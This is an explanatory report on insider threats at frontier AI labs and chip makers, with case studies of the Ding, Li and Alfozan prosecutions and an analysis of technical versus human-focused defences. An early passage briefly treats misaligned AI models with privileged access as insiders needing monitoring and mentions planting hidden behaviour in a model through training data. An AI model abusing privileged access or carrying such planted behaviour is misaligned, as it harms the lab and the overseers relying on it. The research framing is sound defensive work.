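# Insider threats at AI labs and chip makers, and the turn to human-focused defences

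## What insiders can do, and the two kinds of defence

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge will harm the organisation, whether on purpose, under pressure or by mistake. The insider may be an employee, a contractor or a supplier's technician. Insider risk is the likelihood of such harm combined with its size. A receptionist and a systems administrator may be equally likely to make a mistake, but the administrator's mistake can expose far more, so the administrator carries the higher risk.

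Frontier labs and chip makers have particular reason to worry about insider threats because they spend enormous sums on knowledge that one person can sometimes carry out of the building. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Chip makers, also called compute manufacturers, design or make AI chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. The insiders discussed here are people, though some writers now count AI models as insiders too. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies the methods of personnel security to AI models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, urges the US government to monitor models with privileged access much as it monitors staff with security clearances.

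### What there is to take or damage

A lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, but copying the weights only takes a file transfer. A thief with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it, and can usually remove its safeguards with a little further training. But the files are very large and few employees have any reason to move them, so the lab can watch for attempts to do so.

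Training methods are harder to protect. They include the choice and proportions of the data, the changes to the model's structure that helped, and the expensive experiments that failed. Much of this fits on a few pages or in a researcher's memory, and a competitor who learns it can avoid repeating the failed experiments. Plans, such as release dates, purchases of computing power or deals under negotiation, lose their value fastest. They can leak through conversation as easily as through files. A recording device in a meeting room, like the one at OpenAI, can capture them without access to the network.

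An insider at a chip maker can leak designs, process recipes and customer data. A design is the set of files that describe a chip's circuits and their layout. A process recipe specifies the settings, such as temperatures, gas mixtures and exposure times, for the hundreds of steps that turn a silicon wafer into working chips. A rival can buy the same machines and still spend years finding settings that give a good yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Customer data matter most at a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers often compete with one another, and it knows their designs, order volumes and schedules. A leak of this data therefore harms companies that had no say in hiring the leaker.

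An insider can also do damage without taking anything. Someone who can edit training code or data can spoil a training run or plant hidden behaviour in a model, and someone who controls a production line can ruin wafers. Pistillo and colleagues cite the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its network.

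### Malicious, recruited and careless insiders

Renaud et al. (2023) argue in *VISTA*, a classification of insider threats, that organisations can reduce the threat only if they know which kinds of insider they face and which measures suit each. A simple way to divide these threats is by how the harm begins.

Malicious insiders act on their own initiative. Robert Hanssen, a senior official of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, approached Soviet intelligence himself and sold it secrets, on and off, for about two decades. Commercial cases are more ordinary. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report, describes staff who steal data to take to another employer or to start a competing business, and calls these cases notoriously difficult to detect.

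Someone outside the organisation makes the first approach to a coerced or recruited insider, and recruitment can look like a job offer at the start. In 2020, MITRE's *Economic Espionage* study imitated such an approach. Psychologists at MITRE, a US research organisation, posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. They modelled the three messages on real ones and made each bolder than the last. They then invited employees to an hour-long interview, including both those who had reported the approach and those who had not.

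Coercing an employee requires leverage. Verizon cites a finding from NetClean, whose software ran on almost 270,000 work computers, that about one employee in 500 had opened seriously compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content, on a work device. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have about ten employees whom a blackmailer could pressure. The finding includes no count of employees who were actually blackmailed.

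Outsiders can also become insiders by getting hired. North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at many companies under stolen identities, with local accomplices hosting their laptops. Verizon puts their number very roughly in the low thousands, based on an estimated 15,000 stolen identities and three to five in use per worker. Most seem to want the salary, which funds the North Korean state, and its analysts could not substantiate suggestions that the workers also give state hackers access. Some were their employers' top-performing new recruits. Other researchers have seen them moving towards AI jobs.

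Careless insiders mean no harm. For example, an engineer trying to find a bug faster might paste source code into a chatbot through a personal account, sending it to a company that may have no agreement with the employer. This is now common. Verizon reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts. Source code is the type of data they send most often, and 3.2% of recorded policy violations involved research or technical documents, which labs and chip makers depend on.

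### How many breaches involve insiders

Verizon found in its 2026 report that insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18% the year before. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, not if it was merely exposed. Insiders were involved in 11% of breaches at information companies and 5% at manufacturers, the two sectors closest to AI labs and chip makers.

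Many of the breaches in the 12% were errors rather than theft, such as a letter or email sent to the wrong recipient, a database left open to the internet, or a lost device. Errors caused 1,750 breaches, about 8% of the total, while 766, about 3%, involved someone misusing their access. For 60% of the misuse cases, the motive on record is convenience, typically an employee emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. Money accounts for 33%, and espionage and grudges for about 4% each. If those proportions hold across all the misuse cases, insiders who set out to profit from a breach or to do harm account for between 1% and 2% of all breaches.

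The fall from 18% is also weaker evidence than it looks. This year the analysts gathered data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, nearly all of them run by outsiders. Adding these breaches to the total lowers the insiders' share even if insiders cause as many breaches as before. Verizon attributes part of the decline in misuse to changes in its contributors and in what they can detect. It also defines insiders more narrowly than the definition above, counting former employees as external and a supplier's staff as partners.

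Many insider incidents never reach a database. Randy Trzeciak, director of the National Insider Threat Center at CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baker (2021), in *FBI Encounters*, that companies handle about three in four malicious insider incidents internally, without legal action or police. They fear that courts or investigators would do them further harm. His estimate covers only incidents that companies noticed. Surveys can't count the rest, and an insider who copies a document that their job entitles them to read may leave no sign of it.

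Companies probably report losses of trade secrets less often than losses of other data. Disclosure laws mostly concern personal information, which is reflected in the figures, where 98% of the error breaches exposed personal data. A hospital that posts patient records to the wrong address must usually tell the patients, but a company that loses a process recipe has much less reason to tell anyone. A count of breaches also gives both incidents equal weight. The 12% is therefore a poor guide for a lab or a chip maker, because it includes many mistakes that would hardly trouble such a company and misses an unknown number of thefts that would.

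### Technical controls and human-focused defences

Defences against insiders fall into two broad groups. Technical controls act on systems and data, by limiting who can open a file, encrypting it, or raising an alert when it moves. Human-focused defences act on people or draw on knowledge of them, through vetting, personnel data, reports from colleagues or support for staff in difficulty. Research is divided in much the same way. Saddiqa and Ruohonen (2025) reviewed the literature on the psychology of insider threats and found that non-technical research is generally less well known than technical research. They also found that some scholars complain that the field plays down non-technical work, while others call for a balance.

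A useful way to distinguish the two kinds of defence is by the information they use. Technical measures need only a person's identity and role, while human-focused measures draw on how the person is doing, what they have done in the past or what their colleagues have noticed. Several common measures use both kinds of information.

| Measure | Family | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: each person has only the access their task requires | Technical | Roles and permissions |
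| Encryption and network segmentation | Technical | Files, and the connections between systems |
| Two-person control: a sensitive action needs a second person's approval | Technical | The action, whoever asks for it |
| Data loss prevention: software flags or blocks sensitive files leaving the organisation | Technical | File contents and destinations |
| Behavioural analytics: software compares a person's activity with their own past or their peers' and flags departures | Both | Device logs, read as evidence about a person |
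| Review of recent activity when someone resigns or loses their job | Both | A personnel event, then device logs |
| Personnel records joined to device logs | Both | Reviews, pay and job history, alongside file access |
| Vetting before hiring, and continuous vetting (repeated automatic checks afterwards) | Human-focused | Identity, history, finances |
| Reporting by colleagues | Human-focused | What co-workers notice |
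| Staff support, or positive deterrence: treating people well so that fewer want to do harm | Human-focused | Grievance and stress |
| Security training | Human-focused | Habits and knowledge |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Two-person control counts as a technical control here because the rule applies equally to a trusted veteran and a new hire and requires no information about either. But it also depends on the second person's judgement, which may be better if they know the first person well.

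Behavioural analytics is hard to classify as either technical or human-focused. It uses purely technical data (logins, downloads, hours of activity) to judge whether an engineer is behaving unusually. Counting all such software as human-focused would make human-focused defences appear to be growing almost by definition, because nearly every large security product now includes some of it. It is fairer to ask in each case whether information about the person added anything that the file logs alone would not have shown.

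A review on resignation is a simple way to combine the two kinds of defence. When the personnel department learns that someone with access to the most sensitive data is leaving, the security team checks what that person has recently copied. Neither department needs new software or a judgement of the employee's character. Verizon's analysts recommend the review as a starting point and credit it with catching numerous breaches in their dataset, though they give no number.

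### The claim that human-focused defences are gaining ground

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2023) makes an early case for human-focused defences at AI companies. It is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and is addressed to frontier labs, compute manufacturers and the agencies that regulate AI. It divides the remedies into individual, organisational and technical ones. The individual remedies include watching for stress, money trouble and sudden wealth. The organisational ones include clear rules for reporting concerns, a dedicated insider threat manager and flatter hierarchies. The technical ones include regular simulated phishing attacks and familiar tools such as firewalls and access limits, and the post also suggests trying monitoring tools that use personnel or psychological data.

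The post draws on existing research, chiefly a literature review from the RAND Corporation, a technical survey and a Carnegie Mellon study of positive incentives. The author had not yet interviewed security staff at labs or chip makers, and ends by asking for introductions. Parts of the post are out of date. It opens by attributing more than a quarter of breaches to insiders, including careless ones, based on Verizon's 2022 report. It is also inconsistent about vetting. The opening list recommends screening applicants for "dark" personality traits such as deceitfulness, but the body calls this impractical because applicants can hide them. The central argument doesn't depend on either point and has four premises.

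1. **Insiders already have access.** A firewall keeps out people who have no account. An employee who means to copy a design has an account, a badge and often a legitimate reason to open the file, so barriers against outsiders do not stop them. The post still calls technical safeguards necessary, only "not sufficient".

2. **Device data show acts but not motives.** A log may record that an engineer copied 400 files on a Sunday evening. The entry is the same whether the engineer was facing a deadline on Monday or had a job offer from a competitor. Personnel data, in the author's view, supply the missing motive: travel, past projects, performance reviews, and pay over time, including rises that never came.

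3. **Human signals appear earlier.** Alerts on file transfers go off when the files are already moving. Resentment over a missed promotion, debts or a decline in someone's work may be visible for months before that, to a manager or to the person at the next desk. A company that notices in time can offer help, and the theft may never be attempted.

4. **Adding human signals therefore improves defence.** The author's example is a researcher with poor recent reviews. Such a person is likelier to save sensitive files to an unauthorised device than to break through a network firewall, which would take skills they probably lack, so the security team should look harder at their file access than at their network traffic. The post goes further and imagines access that tightens automatically when a person's trust score drops.

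From this the author draws a recommendation and a forecast that technical defence against insiders is becoming more "holistic (and human)". The forecast and the recommendation need different evidence. Job advertisements, security policies and purchases can show that companies are adopting human-focused measures, but a company may adopt a measure because a vendor sells it well or a regulator expects it. Showing that the measures work requires cases in which knowledge of a person stopped a theft, or exposed it sooner, where file logs and access limits would have failed. Thefts that an access limit blocked, or that a transfer alert exposed without anyone knowing anything about the thief's state of mind, count against the recommendation.

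## The Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he looked for work at start-ups in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Companies handle most malicious insider incidents internally, so outsiders seldom learn what the security team saw and when, but Google's investigators had to testify about this at Ding's trial. Their testimony helps test the first two premises of the case for human-focused defences: that insiders already have access, and that device data show what people did but not why.

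### What Ding took

Ding started at Google in May 2019, after working for two chip design companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres. Part of his job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips many companies use for AI, run efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models that ran on them.

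He made most of the uploads between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in them into seven categories. Three concern tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs, and the machines that hold them and the software that manages them. Two concern the machines and software that Google built around the GPUs it buys from another company. The last two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the secrets describe how to join thousands of chips into one computer that can train a large model. They don't include model weights, and most resemble the designs and know-how that a chip maker protects.

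The government's count of stolen files grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentions more than 500 files, and the superseding indictment of February 2025 mentions more than 1,000. After the trial, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* put the government's total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors presented only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

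### His undisclosed work in China

Ding was looking for a job in China well before he took anything. The Wire China, a business magazine that reported on the trial, found that he began messaging a recruiter there in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies in 2021 and early 2022, without success. In May 2022 he spoke to the head of a start-up, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), and made his first uploads the same month. In June Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares.

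Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still employed by Google. He left Rongshu in April and by the end of May was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for making large numbers of AI chips work together. This was close to his work at Google. MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, took a 7% stake, and Ding presented Zhisuan at the firm's investor conference in Beijing on 24 November 2023. A Zhisuan document from that week said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company, although his employment agreement forbade outside work directly related to Google's business.

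Prosecutors argued to the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. His lawyers replied that he took notes to remember his own work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

### How Google found out

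Google's security team first questioned Ding more than eighteen months after his first uploads. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the team worried that he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator called him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, and the investigator closed the case.

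The investigator later testified that Ding was in a very dark room and did not seem to be at the office. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. But Google's badge records showed Ding at his California office that day, because another employee had scanned his badge there at Ding's request on 4, 6 and 8 December.

Google's systems compared the location of badge scans with the location of network logins, and were supposed to send the security team an alert called an "Impossible Location Signal" when the two didn't match. The Wire China reported that the company failed to flag the discrepancy in this case, but the reason is unclear.

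Ding resigned on 26 December and gave 5 January as his last day. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. On or about 29 December, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. The security team suspended his access within about an hour, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day.

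### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In 2025 they raised this to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. The theft charges required proof that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google economically and knew that Google would be harmed. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

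On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding's conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. The charged thefts ended in April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn, and Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never linked the two. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria had let the theft convictions stand in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

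On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment partnerships under a 2023 law against significant trade secret theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists all five. At trial, prosecutors had described MiraclePlus as another party Ding deceived.

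### What Google could have seen at the time

The timeline below draws on the superseding indictment and The Wire China's account of the trial. "Available" marks information that Google or one of its employees had at the time, or that anyone could have looked up. "Hindsight" marks information investigators uncovered later, or that Google had no ordinary way of seeing.

| Date | What technical monitoring recorded or missed | What colleagues, travel, outside work or badge records could have shown |
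|---|---|---|
| Aug 2020 to Apr 2022 | No reported signal | Private messages with a recruiter in China. **Hindsight** |
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Logs recorded the uploads, but no alert led to a review. **Available** | Job offer from Rongshu in June 2022. **Hindsight** |
| Oct 2022 to Mar 2023 | Google logged the network addresses of logins, which would show any work from China. **Available** | Nearly five months away from the California office. **Available**. Investor meetings for Rongshu. **Hindsight** |
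| Aug 2023 | Laptop logs recorded Ding uploading a product video and a MiraclePlus executive opening it. **Available** | Application to MiraclePlus, with a false reference in a Google vice president's name. **Hindsight** |
| 24 and 25 Nov 2023 | No reported signal | Presentation in Beijing, and an online write-up the next day that named Ding and Google. **Available** |
| 2 to 8 Dec 2023 | Google detected 66 uploads but missed the mismatch between laptop and badge. **Available** | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days, in view of a camera. **Available** |
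| Mid to late Dec 2023 | Ding downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer, outside Google's network. **Hindsight** | One-way ticket to Beijing, booked on 14 December. **Hindsight** |
| 26 to 28 Dec 2023 | Logs recorded attempts to open many internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. **Available** | Resignation. **Available** |
| About 29 Dec 2023 | A search of old logs revealed the uploads of 2022 and 2023. **Available** | Outside tip about the Beijing presentation. **Available** |

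The table makes the theft look easy to predict, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. The reader already knows which of Google's many thousands of employees to look at. The table also leaves out everything ordinary that Ding did in four and a half years, and the colleagues who spent months abroad, took a lot of notes or talked to recruiters but stole nothing.

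Even the badge scans, which now look like the clearest warning, could be explained innocently. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge, an intern of his, testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023. She also said Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. A rule that asked staff to report suspicious behaviour would have helped only if she had found Ding's request to scan his badge suspicious.

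The public presentation, the badge scans and the resignation all came at least six months after the main uploads had ended. The signals that came early enough to prevent the theft were mostly private messages, which an employer could not lawfully or practically have read on a personal account. The main exception was the long stay in China. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access from China, so the stay could have prompted a review. But it began five months after the first uploads, so a review could have stopped only the later ones.

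*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends using personnel data such as poor reviews and missed pay rises, but little of that kind appears in Ding's case. The Wire China describes his first year at Google as apparently smooth. He had a new child and was close to getting US permanent residence. A system that scored employees on grievance or stress might well have rated him a low risk.

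### Access and the limits of data loss prevention

Premise 1 holds up well here. Ding had an account, a badge and a job that involved the material he copied. It's less clear that he needed such wide access. Prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled confidential files incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The lawyers had an interest in saying this, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. If they were right about the numbers, Google fell short of least privilege. Tighter limits would have reduced what Ding could take, but he would still have had access to the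 documents he needed for his work.

Once someone has legitimate access, the next technical barrier is data loss prevention software. It looks for signs that a file is sensitive, such as a confidentiality label, certain phrases or the folder it came from, and checks where the file is going. Depending on the rules, it then blocks the transfer, warns the user, alerts an analyst or just keeps a record.

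Google's software logged Ding's uploads but did not recognise them as sensitive. A member of the security team testified that Ding's way of copying had removed contextual details that the software used to identify sensitive material. Software that relies on such details will also miss documents that nobody labelled properly.

The volume of activity also limits monitoring. Google's tools record about six million upload and download events a day. If they flagged only one in 10,000, analysts would have 600 alerts to examine every day, most of them about people doing their jobs. Stricter rules catch more thefts but produce more false alarms, and analysts who see hundreds of false alarms may start to close cases quickly.

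The software also can't stop people from leaving with what they know. In August 2022 the head of Rongshu asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that people's knowledge is not, once they leave the job. He had already uploaded hundreds of documents by then, so he wasn't observing that distinction himself. But the distinction is real, and an engineer who did observe it could still help a competitor a great deal without triggering an alert.

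### Whether knowing his motive would have helped

On 8 December the security team knew that Ding had uploaded 66 files and asked him why. He gave a false but plausible explanation, and the investigator accepted it. Three weeks later the outside tip revealed what he had been doing in China, and the team looked at his logs again and discovered the theft. This fits premise 2, because information about a person gave the team a reason to search.

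Device data contained some evidence of motive, however. Ding had uploaded his product video for MiraclePlus from his work laptop. He had also downloaded a voice-changing program to the laptop the day after someone using the false reference's email account agreed to a phone call. Prosecutors said that Ding had created the account himself. An analyst who saw these entries together would have had good reason to ask about outside work, but only someone already looking at Ding would have put them together.

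Motive is also harder to establish than the premise suggests. The court had private messages, investor presentations and testimony that an employer would not normally have, yet the jury and the judge disagreed about whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Miller (2026) reported that during the trial Judge Chhabria called it "quite plausible" that Ding was a con artist who never believed he could reproduce Google's technology. Chhabria had also said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, so assumptions about nationality may have influenced how the government interpreted the evidence. A security team that tries to infer motives from travel records and performance reviews will have much less evidence than the court did.

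### Whether better technical controls would have been enough

One objection to human-focused defences is that Google could have fixed the technical controls that failed. Any of three changes might have exposed Ding earlier, without Google needing to know his career plans.

1. **Watching the destination.** Google could have blocked or reviewed large transfers from work laptops to personal accounts, whatever the files seemed to contain. Such a rule might have caught the first 129 files in May 2022. It would also have caught many harmless transfers, since convenience is the commonest recorded motive for misuse in Verizon's data, but a company could apply it only to the teams with the most sensitive access.

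2. **Searching further back.** The investigator who questioned Ding on 8 December could have checked his earlier uploads before closing the case. The records existed, and Google found the uploads in them soon after the tip. An earlier search would not have undone the copying, but it might have let Google act before Ding moved the files to his own computer later that month.

3. **A working location alert.** An alert about the badge scans would have told the investigator that Ding was concealing where he was.

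Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that the work of Google's insider threat team was "horrific". Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If so, the case provides little evidence of how well good technical controls would work against a careful thief, because Google's controls missed a careless one.

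The reply is strong, but people must still decide which alerts deserve a full search, and in this case a stranger's tip prompted one. The tip came by luck, not from vetting, personnel data or staff support, so it is weak evidence for building those programmes. It is better evidence for a modest measure such as occasional checks on whether employees with the most sensitive access have undeclared outside businesses, though such a check would probably have found Ding's company only after the main uploads.

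### Why resignation is a period of higher risk

Employees who are about to leave have a new use for their employer's information and will soon lose the chance to copy it. They may also feel that their work partly belongs to them, and the threat of dismissal no longer deters them. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company that developed missile-detection technology, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, over 1,800 of them after he accepted a job with a competitor. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice.

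When an employee is leaving, companies tend to review what the person has recently copied, narrow or end their access, collect their devices and remind them of their duty of confidentiality. Some also ask for a signed statement that the person has kept nothing, but Ding had already signed a false one.

How far back the review goes matters, because Ding's main uploads were almost eight months old when he resigned. A review of the previous 90 days would have found the 66 files from December, which Google already knew about, and missed the rest. Ding also kept his access for about three days after he resigned, and tried to open more internal documents during that time.

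xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has alleged a theft much closer to an employee's departure. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models, alleging that he sold about $7 million of its shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files shortly before he resigned that July. According to xAI, Li admitted at a meeting in August that he had taken files and tried to conceal it, and the company later found further material that he had not disclosed. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

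If xAI's account is right, even a short review at resignation would have covered the period when Li copied the files, whereas finding Ding's main uploads would have required searching more than a year of records. Li's share sale might have given xAI reason to check earlier, but employees of fast-growing companies sell shares for many reasons. A company could reasonably check recent file transfers after a large sale, but it would have much less reason to treat the seller as a suspect.

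## A recording device in an OpenAI meeting room

The Google and xAI cases both involve copied files, but in October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record the conversations of the company's executives. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on or about 28 September. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence. The allegations come from prosecutors, the FBI and his former employer.

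### The charge, the defence and the case so far

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single offence under the federal Wiretap Act, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. It carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Because trying is enough, prosecutors don't have to prove that the recorder picked up a conversation. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

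Senior officials have still treated the case as a matter of national security. Attorney General Todd Blanche described it as an alleged attempt by a Saudi national "to steal sensitive communications" (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press). Prosecutors say Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that his wife and infant son left the country in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official (*Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, CBS News). Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

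His lawyers say that he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the device, and that the couple planned to spend his paternity leave of about two months in Saudi Arabia (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). He had lived in the US for 15 years and had a citizenship interview due in November. The lawyers also say that the military official is his wife's brother-in-law, and that his wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return.

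Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail. At a hearing on 19 October, he objected to a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles that offered to cover the whole bond, whatever its size, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 24 November, he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. The hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

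The two sides also disagree about what the investigation has found. The defence says prosecutors admitted that they had "found no new evidence" of trade secret theft. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of them about possible trade secrets. The blog post *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays both statements from CNBC's reporting and gives 20 January as the start of jury selection. Both statements could be true, because a theft conviction also requires proof of intent, as at Ding's trial, and a recording alone does not prove intent.

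### What investigators found, and when

The recorder came first. The Department of Justice says "OpenAI personnel" discovered it, which could mean either a routine security check or a chance find. Nothing about the device showed whose it was. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reported from the FBI's affidavit that OpenAI could not recover any files from the memory card, so it is unclear whether this recorder ever captured a conversation.

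Camera footage pointed to Alfozan. The conference room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room on ten days in September. On the 28th he was there from 2.18 p.m. to 6.30 p.m. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him entering and checking the place where the recorder had been. No camera recorded anyone planting the device, but this footage is probably the strongest evidence against him, because someone who knew nothing about the recorder would have had little reason to look there.

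His presence near the room is weaker evidence on its own. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, and Alfozan, who worked on the product team according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. Still, office workers routinely walk past rooms they can't use. The figure of ten days is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same cameras filmed his colleagues there.

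The FBI also relies on questions that Alfozan typed into an AI assistant OpenAI provides to its staff. About six weeks before the recorder was placed, he allegedly asked which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met external partners. Tucker adds that Alfozan asked about building addresses and calendars. An engineer arranging a meeting with a supplier might ask all of this, but other questions are harder to explain by his job. According to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, he looked for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and asked which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Gioino asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions had raised an alert before the recorder was found, but had received no reply by publication.

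On 5 October, the day of the footage from inside the room, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder, and removed the recorder. He collected the bag from lost property the next day and reported several things stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and earphones, but not the recorder. Prosecutors can argue that he didn't want to draw attention to it, though people also forget things when they list what was in a bag.

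| Evidence | When it happened | When it entered the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the staff AI assistant | From about mid-August | After the discovery, as far as anyone has said |
| Office footage of Alfozan near the room | Ten days in September | After the discovery |
| The recorder | In place from about 28 September | 30 September |
| Prompts about making such a recorder, from a chatbot account linked to his wife, who faces no charge | 24 to 30 September | After the discovery |
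| Footage from inside the room | 5 October | After the discovery, from a camera that OpenAI added because of it |
| Bag with a second recorder | 5 October | After the discovery |
| Audio files on his personal computer | Throughout September | After the discovery |

OpenAI had two of these, the assistant's logs and the office footage, before 30 September. Both record things employees do all the time, and only the recorder gave anyone a reason to put them together. Similarly, the outside tip about Ding's presentation in Beijing gave Google a reason to examine its upload logs.

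The recorder was placed on 28 September and found on the 30th, so it can't account for audio files recorded throughout September. If prosecutors are right about those files, they came from another device, or from meetings that Alfozan attended himself. The difference matters in court because federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in. It also matters for judging OpenAI's security, because the company found one recorder within about two days, but someone may have been recording its meetings for weeks before that.

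### OpenAI's account of its own investigation

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and identified the employee who had planted it a few days earlier. It then fired Alfozan and thanked the FBI for moving quickly. It also said it had evidence that he planned to put recorders in other parts of the building.

The statement quoted by Tucker does not specify which records the models examined or how much of the work people did. The claim is plausible, because searching weeks of camera footage and assistant logs for one person is slow for an analyst and suits a model well. But OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in crediting them. The company credits them with tracing the recorder to Alfozan, which they could do only after someone had found it.

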